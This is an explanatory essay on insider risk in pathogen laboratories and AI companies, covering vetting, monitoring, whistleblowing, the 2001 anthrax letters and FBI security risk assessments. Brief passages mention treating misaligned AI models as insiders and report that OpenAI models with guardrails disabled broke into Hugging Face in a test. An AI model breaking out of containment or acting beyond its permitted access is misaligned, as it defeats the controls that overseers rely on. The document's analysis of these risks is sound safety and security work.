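# Insider risk in dangerous research: vetting, monitoring and whistleblowing in pathogen laboratories and AI companies

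## Insiders and the tools used to manage them

An insider is someone with authorised access to an organisation's dangerous materials, systems or knowledge. Insider risk is the chance that such a person causes serious harm, whether on purpose, under pressure or by carelessness. Banks, armies and nuclear plants have long dealt with this risk, mostly as theft, spying and sabotage. The risk is graver in laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens and in companies that build the most powerful AI models, where one trusted employee may be able to reach something that could kill a great many people. The chief worry there is catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of research materials, models or knowledge to cause mass harm. But those same employees are also the people most likely to notice when their own organisation is doing something dangerous, and monitoring them can discourage them from saying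 so.

Insiders are usually defined broadly. *Defining Insider Threats*, a web page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), includes anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's people, buildings, information, equipment or networks. This includes cleaners with badges, repair contractors, and former employees who remember how the system works. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) proposes also counting AI models with access to government secrets, but most existing rules cover only people.

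Walls and passwords keep out unauthorised people but do little to stop someone who is allowed inside. An outside attacker must first break through a company's defences, whereas insiders "start with legitimate credentials and familiarity with systems", according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on tampered AI models.

An insider's familiarity with a workplace can matter as much as his credentials. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with trying to record private conversations. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recorder hidden in toilet paper in a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room, about two days after someone had put it there. The engineer had no authority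 to enter that room, but his job let him into the building. The criminal complaint also alleges that he had used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. He is presumed innocent, and *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) notes that prosecutors had alleged neither a motive nor a foreign sponsor.

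### Types of insider

US law regulates who may possess, use or transfer certain pathogens and toxins, called select agents. The most dangerous are called Tier 1 agents. The *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* from the Federal Select Agent Program, the government body in charge, describes three kinds of insider who might misuse a Tier 1 agent. An infiltrator joins the laboratory with malevolent intent, posing as an ordinary researcher. A coerced employee gives access or expertise to outsiders who have threatened or manipulated them. A legitimate user, whose job requires the agent, turns to misuse after "a significant life changing event".

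A background check is more likely to catch some of these people than others. The infiltrator already has something to hide when interviewed, so a check might find it, though a patient infiltrator with a clean record would pass. The coerced employee may have been honest when hired and come under pressure later, through a debt or a threat to a relative. A check at hiring cannot detect the legitimate user who turns, because the intention does not exist yet. The FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a scientist who had worked in an Army laboratory for many years.

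Some organisations do not try to stop every kind of insider. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes an earlier version of the security policy of Anthropic, another leading AI company. The policy promised controls against "basic insider risk" but put "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope. Under that wording, Anthropic did not commit to stopping an employee working under pressure from a foreign intelligence service.

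Insiders can also cause harm without meaning to. CISA distinguishes negligence from accident. A negligent employee knows the rules but ignores them, for example by holding a secure door open for a stranger or putting off a security update. An example of an accident is mistyping an email address and sending a confidential document to a competitor. In AI companies, much of the danger comes from conversation. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts on how the techniques behind advanced models might leak. Some thought that an idea worth years of research could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Other insiders break rules for what seems a good reason. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* lists these "well-meaning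 rule breakers" alongside malicious, negligent and coerced insiders.

A laboratory director or chief executive can use the organisation's own staff, stocks and models for a dangerous end, but all these descriptions assume a sound organisation with an unsound member. A director might order experiments that no safety committee has approved, or an executive might have a model's restrictions removed for private purposes. CISA's general definition of insider threat refers to harm to the organisation, so it is a poor fit for a leader who may be enriching the company while endangering everyone outside it. Because leaders also decide whom to screen, who reads the computer logs and where complaints go, the remaining safeguard against them may be a junior employee who objects.

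### What an insider could take or misuse

A thief who wanted nuclear material for a bomb would need a substantial quantity, and a careful stock-take could show the loss. ASPR's *Personnel Reliability*, a guidance page from the US health department's preparedness office, notes that pathogens, by contrast, can occur in nature and that a person can grow large quantities from a minimal starting sample. A researcher could take a trace from a vial and leave the vial in the freezer, and a count of the vials would not show the theft.

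An attacker needs more than a sample, because growing a pathogen, keeping it potent and spreading it all take skill. A burglar who stole a vial might not know what to do with it. An insider often has both access and skill, because the job that gives access to the agent also teaches people how to handle it. The select agent guidance therefore counts handing over expertise, and not just material, as a form of insider threat.

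The nearest equivalent in AI to a pathogen sample is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief who copied the weights could run the model with only computing power and the model's architecture, or basic design, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. The developer's restrictions and monitoring would no longer apply. Stolen weights are easier to use than a stolen pathogen because they give a thief what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "immediate, deployable capability", with no further research.

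Model weights are harder to carry out of the building, though. Those of a leading model take up terabytes of storage, and RAND expected that size to make copying easier to spot or prevent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing models from Meta and Mistral. The findings are compatible because both companies had already given copies to selected outsiders, and a leak by a trusted recipient is not quite a theft. An insider could leak a model in the same way.

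Staff can also take know-how with them when they leave. A rival with computing power and engineers could apply a stolen training method to successive generations of models, though the method is not itself a working model and is of little use to anyone without those resources. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* mentions a man whom US prosecutors charged with taking AI trade secrets from Google to start a company in China. It also mentions an intern who allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code, though this allegation rests on a Chinese news report and few details are public. CISA warned of similar damage when it revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports the agency's concern that insiders with privileged access could corrupt a model's training data or change the model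 directly.

An insider may be able to do harm without removing or altering anything. AI models sold to the public have safety limits, such as training to refuse requests for help with weapons, but some company staff work with models that lack those limits in order to test what the models can do. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers had purposely switched off the safety guardrails for a test in which the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in was a failure of containment, and nobody has suggested that an employee intended it, but it shows that companies do run models without these limits. A malicious employee with access to such a model could ask it dangerous questions on the company's own computers. The only trace would be a record of the questions, if the company kept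 one and somebody read it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says more generally that the models a developer uses internally add to the harm that a malicious insider can do.

### Vetting, monitoring, access limits and reporting

Vetting means checking a person's background and suitability before giving them access. Everyone who works with select agents in the United States must pass an FBI check. Some institutions also run a personnel reliability programme, which certifies staff as reliable and can remove them from sensitive work. Such programmes were first used for nuclear and chemical weapons. ASPR says they can include interviews with referees, psychological tests, credit checks and polygraph examinations, but cautions that such measures can reduce insider risk, not eliminate it. AI companies are at an earlier stage. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore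 and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, includes vetting adapted to sensitive AI work among the measures that governments and companies still need to develop together.

Monitoring continues the checks after a person has started work. For Tier 1 agents it combines observation, self-reports and reports by colleagues; in a company it may also involve cameras and computer logs. After OpenAI found the recorder, it installed a camera in the conference room. According to the FBI, the camera filmed the engineer coming back to look behind the television. Monitoring can be slow, however. Security Today quotes research, cited by CISA, in which organisations took an average of 81 days to contain an insider incident, by which time a vial or a set of model weights could be long gone.

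Limits on access reduce what any one person can reach, whatever their character. Futurism, relaying a Financial Times report, described a system that OpenAI calls "information tenting". Fewer employees may see sensitive work, they may discuss it only in certain spaces, and the company's computers cannot connect to the wider internet without approval. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that some researchers drew a similar lesson from the recorder case. However, people who cannot see each other's work cannot help with it or notice problems with it.

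Reporting channels let staff raise concerns with a manager, a security officer, a hotline or an outside regulator. Peer reporting means telling the organisation about a colleague's worrying behaviour. The Federal Select Agent Program requires Tier 1 laboratories to have a peer-reporting procedure for anything that could affect a person's ability to work safely with the agents or protect the agents from theft, loss or release. Whistleblowing means reporting danger or wrongdoing by the organisation itself, either internally or to an outside body.

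The distinction between peer reporting and whistleblowing matters because the organisation's interests differ. It generally wants to hear that a technician has begun to behave strangely, and under the select agent guidance, leaders should protect the person who reports it from retribution. It may not want to hear that its own safety tests are a sham, and the manager who receives that complaint may be the one responsible for the tests. Punishing an employee for raising a concern is called retaliation. A peer reporter has most to fear from the colleague they reported, whereas a whistleblower has most to fear from the employer. A laboratory could therefore run an excellent hotline for peer reports and still handle whistleblowing badly.

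### When a warning looks like a theft

Suppose an engineer at an AI company copies sixty internal files to a personal drive one evening. The next morning she sends an encrypted message to a university biologist with no connection to the company. The security team's software flags the copying.

She may be a thief, using the biologist to pass a competitor files on how the company trains its models. Or she may be a whistleblower, and the files may be test results showing that a new model gives usable advice on making a virus more contagious. Her manager has told her twice that the release date will not move, and she wants an expert to tell her whether she has understood the results before she goes to a regulator. The computer log is the same in both cases, and she has reason to be secretive in both, for fear of arrest if she is a thief or dismissal if she is a whistleblower.

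To tell the stories apart, somebody has to read the files, find out who the biologist is and ask what she tried first. That takes time and judgement, and if she is a whistleblower, the company judging her is also the one she accuses. A good motive also doesn't make her act safe. The test results may contain the dangerous advice, and sending them to another person would then add to the risk that worries her.

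Official definitions do not settle whether she is a threat. CISA lists "unauthorized disclosure of information" alongside espionage and sabotage, which would make her a threat in either story. Yet the same page describes intentional threats as acts for personal benefit or out of a personal grievance, which fits only the thief. Pistillo and colleagues read the common definitions broadly, so that harm counts "even if the insider believes their actions are righteous or harmless".

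OpenAI made two kinds of accusation against insiders within weeks of each other in 2026. *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports its claim that a former employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitched the device to Apple. *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two safety researchers and a programme manager left after allegedly sharing sensitive details with an outside AI testing group.

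There are four main views about what protects best against insiders. Supporters of vetting and monitoring hold that dangerous people often show warning signs, and that an organisation that looks for these signs can remove such people in time. Others distrust any attempt to judge character and would limit access so that no single person can do catastrophic harm. Many scientists would rather rely on colleagues and laboratory leaders, who see each other every day and may notice problems that no database records. Those who put whistleblowers first argue that the organisation itself may be the danger, so the law should protect staff who warn about it.

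## The 2001 anthrax letters and the warning signs about Bruce Ivins

Supporters of all four views use the 2001 anthrax letters as evidence. That autumn, someone posted anthrax spores to two US senators and to news organisations in New York and Florida, killing five people and sickening 17 others. The dead, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), were a photo editor in Florida, two postal workers in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. About 10,000 more people took antibiotics in case they had been exposed. The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax since 1980 at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He took a fatal overdose in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tried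 the case.

### From Steven Hatfill to Bruce Ivins

The letters were postmarked in two batches, on 18 September and 9 October 2001. Their wording imitated Islamist terrorists, but the spores appeared to come from a laboratory. They belonged to the Ames strain, which scientists had found in nature only once, in a dead cow in Texas in 1981. Investigators identified 18 laboratories that held the strain, 15 of them in the United States. As far as they knew, none kept it as a dry powder, so the sender also had to know how to dry it. That December, the anthrax expert Martin Hugh-Jones told the Wall Street Journal that someone in his field knew the sender.

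Investigators first suspected the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, who had worked at USAMRIID from 1997 to 1999. Within four months of the attacks, eight people had given his name to the FBI. He had boasted to co-workers that he knew how to weaponise anthrax and had commissioned a report on what an anthrax letter could do, and his training slides showed such an attack. Pharmacy records showed that two days before each mailing he had refilled a prescription for Cipro, then the only drug officially approved for treating inhaled anthrax.

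Most of this turned out to have an innocent explanation. Hatfill had been taking Cipro at least partly for a stubborn sinus and bronchial infection, and people in biodefence often wrote attack scenarios for training. But his name had become public in August 2002, and investigators did not conclusively rule him out until genetic tests led them to a flask in rooms he had never had access to. The government later paid him a settlement.

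Hatfill was the best-known false lead, but the Department of Justice lists 18 other people whom investigators examined and excluded, including a researcher whose odd behaviour had worried a former colleague and a disgruntled scientist with an apparent grudge against a past employer. In all, the FBI and the postal inspectors looked into more than 1,000 people. Many harmless scientists had something in their lives that looked sinister to investigators searching for the attacker.

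The genetic work began when a technician grew spores from the letters for longer than usual and noticed that a small share of the colonies differed from the rest in texture and colour. Scientists traced the differences to mutations and built tests for four of them. The FBI then collected 1,070 samples, aiming to cover every stock of Ames anthrax it could find, and eight of them contained all four mutations. Laboratory records showed that all eight came from a single flask, RMR-1029, which Ivins had prepared in October 1997 and kept in a walk-in refrigerator.

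Investigators questioned the other people with access to the flask or to samples from it and ruled them out, but the evidence against Ivins grew. Entry records showed that he had been alone in the laboratory late at night and at weekends just before each mailing, and he could not give a convincing reason. The postbox used for the letters was in Princeton, New Jersey, outside an office of Kappa Kappa Gamma, a student sorority that had obsessed him for some 40 years. He had feared that the Army would end the anthrax vaccine programme he had spent his career on, and the attacks revived it.

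### Who knew what

Clinicians were the first to see that Ivins was troubled. After his death, the government obtained psychiatric records going back to 1978, two years before the Army hired him. According to the Associated Press story in CBS News' *Panel*, he showed a dangerous side to a psychiatrist he saw about a year before he started at Fort Detrick. He later admitted to prosecutors that he had stolen a fellow researcher's laboratory notebooks in the late 1970s and had burgled two sorority houses, all without being caught. *The Anthrax Files* names the researcher as Nancy Haigwood (Rockwood, 2011).

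A new psychiatrist treated Ivins from 2000 until he died. A therapist who knew Ivins in 2008 told a court that this psychiatrist had called him homicidal, and that Ivins had plotted revenge with poison as far back as 2000. Her account is second-hand, but another clinician may have been alarmed at about the same time. In March 2001 Ivins wrote to a friend that an earlier therapist "wanted to get me put in jail".

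That friend was one of two women he had worked with and grown dependent on. She had left USAMRIID in the summer of 1999, and over the next few years he sent her hundreds of emails. In June 2000 he told her his paranoia was "REALLY scary". In July he wrote that his psychiatrist and counsellor suspected paranoid personality disorder, a lasting pattern of deep mistrust of other people. In August he described "incredible paranoid, delusional thoughts" and said he always tried to put on a good front at work. The second woman still worked at the institute but was looking for another job. He had confided in her too, and he had also stolen her computer password and was reading her messages.

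On 16 October 2001, the day after the letter to Senator Tom Daschle reached USAMRIID for testing, the second woman wrote to the first that Ivins had been "an absolute manic basket case" for days. By then he was helping the investigation. The institute had him and his colleagues analyse the powder from that letter, and he reported that the spores were too pure to be "garage" spores.

In December 2001 the FBI asked the American Society for Microbiology to appeal to its members for tips, and Haigwood replied. When agents interviewed her in early 2002, she told them that Ivins had behaved obsessively towards her for years, seemed unstable and worked with anthrax. Her tip was one of more than 17,000 leads, many of which must have sounded similar.

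His managers also missed a chance that winter. Ivins swabbed his building for anthrax without permission, found it around his own work area, then cleaned his office and laboratory and told nobody. This breach of the rules did not stand out among the site's other safety failures. The Army later investigated contamination at the building, and its 361-page report, as The Washington Times (2008) describes it, found lax safety procedures across the site and supervision that sometimes fell to junior staff without proper training. The laboratories had also failed to report exposures to dangerous bacteria adequately.

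Ivins kept his job, and in September 2004 the Army granted him a security clearance. On 31 March 2005, when early genetic results were pointing towards his flask, FBI agents asked him about his emails. He acknowledged that he had been seeing a psychologist and had been diagnosed with paranoid personality disorder. In an email that Rockwood reproduces, Ivins wrote that the interview left him so "crushed" that he "had to be taken out of the biocontainment suites for several months"; he later returned to them.

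The Army took away Ivins's access to the Ames strain only in November 2007, after agents searched his house, and suspended his access to all laboratories in March 2008, after he failed to report an accident promptly. Neither decision came from a routine check on his fitness, and the first came more than two and a half years after he told the FBI of his diagnosis. He could still come to work, and in early July 2008 a co-worker told agents that he was in his office, behaving erratically and talking to himself.

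Two days later, on 9 July, he told a therapy group that he owned a bullet-proof vest and planned to kill colleagues and others he held a grudge against. The social worker leading the group called the police, who took him to hospital. On 24 July a second hospital judged him no danger to himself or anyone else and released him over the social worker's objections. He took the overdose two days later.

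### What the behavioural panel found

In July 2009 Royce Lamberth, chief judge of the federal district court in Washington, authorised an Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel to study Ivins's mental health and draw lessons for preventing future attacks. Its nine members were six psychiatrists, a toxicologist and two officials of the American Red Cross. They published a 285-page report in March 2011, with the most sensitive medical details blacked out.

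The panel concluded that the Army could have found out about Ivins from records it was entitled to request. He had left his psychiatric history off his annual medical forms. But he had given investigators the name of the psychiatrist he saw before he was hired, and nobody interviewed her or asked for her notes. The findings, most of which Lake (2012) reproduces on a blog about the case, describe a series of similar omissions. Background investigators did not pursue inconsistencies in what he told them. When clinicians sent back incomplete answers, no one called to ask for the rest. Some clinicians also left out significant facts that they knew or could have found in colleagues' notes.

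Ivins had signed several waivers of his right to medical confidentiality, so privacy law did not stop his doctors from speaking. The panel acknowledged that they may have believed it did, which would have had much the same effect.

The panel held that Ivins's record would have disqualified him from a "secret" clearance and so kept him away from anthrax both before and after 2001. Refusing him a clearance could have prevented the attacks only if he was first cleared before them, and the accounts of when that happened seem to conflict. An Army spokeswoman gave the date as September 2004, three years after the letters. But the panel also found that many of the civilian clinicians who treated him before 2001 "did not know that he had a security clearance", which means he already had one. There were most likely two decisions. The federal personnel office carried out the checks on laboratory staff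 when Ivins joined in 1980, and the Army has run its own since at least 2001, so the 2004 date probably marks a later Army clearance. If so, the failure was worse, because the Army approved him again after the attacks, when he had been in psychiatric treatment for years and the FBI had Haigwood's warning on file.

The spokeswoman also said that periodic reinvestigations of cleared staff only became mandatory in 2009. Civilians like Ivins did not face routine drug and alcohol tests either, though by 2008 he was drinking heavily and misusing sleeping pills. The panel recommended fuller access to medical records and better training for the investigators who check them. Its report said that the attacks "could have been anticipated — and prevented" (Los Angeles Times, quoted in KUNC, 2011).

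### Why nobody put it together

Each group knew a different part of the story. The early psychiatrists knew about Ivins's darker thoughts, but many did not know about his clearance. The panel reported that these psychiatrists would have advised against the clearance if anyone had consulted them. The Army knew about his clearance and access and had a psychiatrist's name on a form, but it never learned what she would have said. Haigwood had known him since his university days and could describe his fixation on her, but she did not work with him and could not see his medical file.

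The two women who received Ivins's emails probably knew the most about his state of mind in 2000 and 2001, but the emails were mostly a friend's account of his illness and treatment. He told them he was taking medication and seeing a counsellor, and that he dreaded becoming like people with paranoid illnesses who had done terrible things. He asked one of them to keep it to herself, but said she should of course tell "the right people" if somebody was about to commit a crime. None of the messages from before the attacks that the Department of Justice published contains a threat to use anthrax. If a colleague had shown them to a manager, Ivins might have lost his career for having sought help.

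Most people at work saw Ivins as merely eccentric. He juggled at children's parties and wrote comic verses for colleagues who were leaving. He was also one of the country's leading experts on growing anthrax spores, and other laboratories called him for advice. In 2001, when managers considered moving him to a different disease, he protested in words that could easily have been taken for professional pride: "I am an anthrax researcher! This is what I do."

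The panel harshly criticized Ivins's colleagues for not reporting his decline in his last months, which many of them saw. At one point he had a black eye from a drunken fall. But by then the FBI was watching him closely and had searched his home, so his colleagues could reasonably have assumed that the authorities knew more than they did. Their silence in 2008 is poor evidence of what they would have noticed or reported in 2001.

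Better information sharing might not have been enough either. The psychiatrist who treated Ivins from 2000 to 2008 knew a great deal about him, and at one point recommended committing him to hospital involuntarily because he was suicidal and homicidal. The panel found that even after that, the psychiatrist maintained that Ivins should have full access to agents such as anthrax. It concluded that employers should get fitness-for-duty opinions from a clinician who is not treating the employee. But staff at the hospital that released Ivins in July 2008 knew about his threats and also misjudged the danger he posed, at least to himself.

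### Doubts about his guilt

Officials first set out their evidence in August 2008. *Government Asserts Ivins Acted Alone* (Johnson, Wilber and Eggen, 2008) described a case centred on a near-perfect match between spores and on Ivins's late nights in the laboratory. Critics questioned the FBI's conclusions, and the bureau then asked the National Research Council, an independent scientific body, to review the science. The council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found the link to the flask "not as conclusive" as the Department of Justice had stated.

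The reviewers agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain and that the genetic results were consistent with an origin in RMR-1029, but not that the results proved it. Some of the same mutations might have arisen independently in another batch, a possibility that the FBI had not rigorously explored. The powder could not have come straight from the flask, because someone would have had to grow new spores from a sample and purify them. The reviewers found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill this needed or how long it took, which could have been anything from two or three days to several months.

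The last two findings affect the strength of the case against Ivins. The government had ruled out some people with access to the flask partly because they lacked the ability to make such spores. That reason is weaker if nobody can say how much ability the work required. The nights Ivins spent alone just before each mailing also fit a job lasting a few days much better than one that took months.

The council offered no opinion on whether Ivins was guilty. Alice Gast, who chaired the review, said that the science fitted the FBI's conclusions but was "not as definitive as stated", the Associated Press (2011) reported. Ivins's lawyer, Paul Kemp, told the Los Angeles Times (2011) that the review turned the FBI's smoking gun "into smoke and mirrors". The FBI replied that it had relied on the whole investigation. It did have much evidence besides the genetics, including Ivins's changing accounts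 of whether he could use a drying machine that was officially in his charge. Several other points, such as the sorority and the code book he threw away, are suggestive mainly to someone who already suspects him. The evidence makes Ivins a strong suspect, but it is weakest at ruling out everyone else.

The behavioural panel did not resolve this, although it concluded that the psychiatric records supported the government's case. Its chairman, Gregory Saathoff, had consulted for the FBI on the anthrax investigation. He also suggested the panel and picked the other members, according to a Los Angeles Times article that Valtin (2011) quotes on a critical blog. The panel's report described the people he proposed as independent, with no previous involvement in the case. A commentary in The Hospitalist, a medical publication, objected that an expert who advises the police and then assesses their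 suspect may be biased without knowing it. It added that most of the panel's behavioural analysts were not board-certified in forensic psychiatry, the specialty that deals with legal cases.

The panel's reasoning also had a problem. *FBI's Shrinks-4-Hire*, a post on the national security blog emptywheel, notes that the panel began from the claim that Ivins's flask "held the anthrax used in the attacks", which the council had just called unproven. The report's public summary also doesn't explain why Ivins would have wanted to kill Senator Patrick Leahy. A panel that already accepts that a man had the means and opportunity will read his medical file as the history of a poisoner, treating his burglaries as practice for posting letters unseen and his cheerfulness at work as a disguise.

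Hindsight also affects the claim about prevention. The panel studied Ivins in depth, already believing that he had done it, and did not compare him with other laboratory staff who had psychiatric histories and harmed nobody. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), none of the panel's members believed that a profile of the typical bioterrorist exists. Without such a profile, someone reading Ivins's file could conclude that he was unfit for the work but could not reliably judge how likely he was to attack anyone.

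Some of the most alarming evidence also comes from after the FBI began to press him. Ivins said a deep depression began with the March 2005 interview, and he made his threats in July 2008, soon after his lawyers told him to expect an indictment and a possible death penalty. These events show that he had become dangerous by then, but they are much weaker evidence about how dangerous he was in 2001.

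### Lessons that hold even if he was innocent

The panel's account of the Army's failures does not depend on whether Ivins sent the letters. The Army let him work with anthrax for 27 years without once reading the psychiatric records he had given it permission to read. Its checks relied on applicants to be honest about the things they had most reason to hide, and when Ivins did supply a lead, nobody followed it up.

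The stock records were poor, whoever sent the letters. Investigators found that Ivins had not recorded 14 withdrawals from RMR-1029, and that about 220 millilitres of a roughly one-litre supply were unaccounted for in his log. Some of this was careless arithmetic and some was ordinary sharing between scientists. But a few drops would have been enough to start a new culture, so no one could have used the log to show that nothing was missing. The panel also noted that Ivins could enter the containment rooms at any hour with nobody watching, which is a reason to limit access whether or not he was a murderer.

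It also remains likely that an insider sent the letters or was the source of the spores, because the Ames strain was almost unknown outside laboratories. The main reason for doubt is an undisclosed site overseas where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme. Tests there found inconsistent traces of Ames DNA but no live bacteria, and the National Research Council asked for a fuller review of the results.

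If Ivins was innocent, proper vetting might not have stopped the letters. Disqualifying him in 1980 would have removed a troubled man from the laboratory but left the real attacker at work, perhaps with a clean medical record. His innocence would also mean that the attacker escaped an investigation that took seven years and 600,000 working hours, and that the FBI pursued two innocent scientists in succession, the second of whom killed himself.

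## The case for vetting staff and watching them after they are hired

The anthrax letters killed five people, even though anthrax rarely spreads from one person to another. An insider who released a contagious agent could kill many more. Supporters of vetting and monitoring argue that because one employee could do so much harm, a check that seldom catches anyone may still be worth the money and the loss of privacy.

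They also point to the traces that suspects leave, such as Ivins's psychiatric history, which the Army could have uncovered. The Army could have moved a man in his condition to less dangerous work without predicting a murder, much as an airline can ground a pilot who drinks without showing that he would have crashed.

People can also change after they are hired, so supporters want the checks to continue for as long as someone has access. The number of people involved is small enough to make this practical. At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program (2025) counted 8,902 people approved to handle select agents, at 230 registered organisations.

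The United States has vetted some scientists for decades. *Bridging Science and Security for Biological Research* (Berger, Roderick and colleagues, 2014), a report on a meeting between scientists, university administrators and the FBI, traces the first such programme for research to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under that law the FBI investigated the character, associations and loyalty of people applying to work on nuclear weapons. Most of the scientists vetted in the following decades worked in defence, while universities were concerned mainly with export rules and intellectual property. Vetting was extended to civilian biologists after the anthrax letters.

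### The FBI check

Congress created the Security Risk Assessment (SRA) in the Bioterrorism Act of 2002, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005). It is a search of electronic records, with no interview or psychological test. Everyone who will have access to a select agent must pass it, and "access" includes being able to get hold of the agent as well as handling it. A cleaner who could open the freezer therefore needs approval, unless an approved colleague escorts him or the laboratory adds more locks.

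The process starts with the laboratory's Responsible Official, who answers to the government for its select agents. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*, this official registers the applicant and obtains an identifying number. The applicant then fills in Form FD-961. The official reviews and signs it, and the laboratory sends it with two sets of fingerprints to the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group.

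*Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (Walker and Cassidy, 2024), written by two of the group's analysts, lists the records the group searches. The group compares the fingerprints with criminal, military and immigration files and with data from the Canadian police. It searches by name for warrants, the no-fly list, refused gun purchases and mental health records held by the military and the Department of Veterans Affairs. The analysts also check police incident reports, including those on traffic incidents, and classified FBI files on current investigations.

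Although the search is wide, the test it serves is narrow. The analysts report only whether the applicant meets one of the grounds for exclusion that Congress wrote into law, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture then grants or refuses access. Anyone who meets one of the main grounds is a "restricted person", whom the government must refuse. These grounds cover:

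- people under indictment for, or convicted of, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, and fugitives from justice
- unlawful users of controlled drugs
- people who are in the United States illegally
- people whom an authority has committed to a mental institution or, in the statute's dated wording, "adjudicated as a mental defective"
- people with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces
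- nationals of countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents, and anyone acting for those governments
- members and agents of terrorist organisations

Officials have more discretion when someone is only under suspicion. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* says the programme may, but need not, refuse someone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of a terrorist crime, of knowing involvement with a violent group or of being a foreign agent. The drug rule is stricter, and someone who has smoked marijuana within the past year is restricted even in a state where the drug is legal.

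Approval lasts at most three years. To renew it, the employee submits a new form, normally without new fingerprints. Between renewals, an FBI service automatically notifies the risk assessment group if the police arrest an approved person. The group also enrols every foreign-born applicant in a similar service run by the Department of Homeland Security, which alerts the group when that person's details appear in a later submission to the department's biometric database. Someone who fails the check can appeal within 180 days but stays barred in the meantime.

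The programme can cancel an approval at any time, and a laboratory can withdraw a person's access when they no longer need it. The laboratory must then ensure that the access has ended by collecting keys, changing locks or disabling passwords. The programme also removes the person's SRA data. This presumably stops the arrest notices, even though a departing scientist still has the skills that made the notices useful.

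Refusals are rare, with 18 in 2024, and the check would not have excluded Ivins, the man the FBI blamed for the letters. The programme began in 2003 and he kept his access until November 2007, so he presumably passed. His burglaries had never led to a conviction, and seeing a psychiatrist is not a ground for exclusion. Berger and colleagues point out that criminal background checks identify only some of the people who might cause harm.

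### Extra checks for the most dangerous agents

Since 2012, laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents have had to meet additional requirements. In 2024 there were 119 such laboratories, about half of all registered organisations. The regulation (eCFR) requires each laboratory's security plan to include procedures for assessing people's suitability before they get access and reassessing it afterwards.

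The Federal Select Agent Program recommends judging the "whole person", which means weighing good and bad information together. A laboratory might confirm an applicant's degrees with the university, check where he has lived and ask former colleagues whether he is honest, emotionally stable or vulnerable to coercion. The programme suggests looking harder at applicants who will supervise others, including their past grievances, what departing staff said about them and how many of their subordinates stayed. These additional checks are among the few in the system for identifying dangerous supervisors.

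A criminal record that the SRA would ignore can matter here. Several arrests without a conviction might suggest instability, for example, but the laboratory should also consider how long ago they happened and what the person has done since. Volunteering an old offence counts somewhat in an applicant's favour, while hiding one raises a new doubt about his honesty.

Once staff have access, the laboratory must keep assessing them through its own monitoring and through their reports about themselves and one another. The Federal Select Agent Program suggests occupational health evaluations, periodic checks of criminal records and visa status, and yearly performance reviews that cover safety and security. Staff get yearly training on insider threats and behaviours of concern. They must report worrying behaviour, and the laboratory should give them a confidential way to do so.

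If the laboratory discovers legal grounds to exclude someone, the Responsible Official must remove that person's access immediately and tell the government. For less serious concerns, the laboratory can restrict access temporarily or permanently under its own policy. The programme also encourages laboratories to let people opt out of Tier 1 work. A scientist going through a divorce or a breakdown can step back without anyone having to declare her unfit, which makes it easier for her to be honest about the problem.

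These rules are weak because they leave so much to each laboratory. Drug tests, credit checks and continuing medical monitoring are all optional, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* on suitability. Government inspectors review the plan and records and interview staff, but at a minimum they look for a formal description of the programme and evidence that everyone involved has enrolled and had adequate training, so a careless university could pass as well as a careful one. A laboratory hosting a visiting trainee may also accept checks made by the trainee's home laboratory, and so rely on another institution's standards.

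This freedom is partly deliberate, because a federal advisory board recommended in 2009 against imposing uniform practices on universities. Supporters of vetting can reply that the laboratories that most need a good programme are the least likely to design one.

### The military's reliability programme

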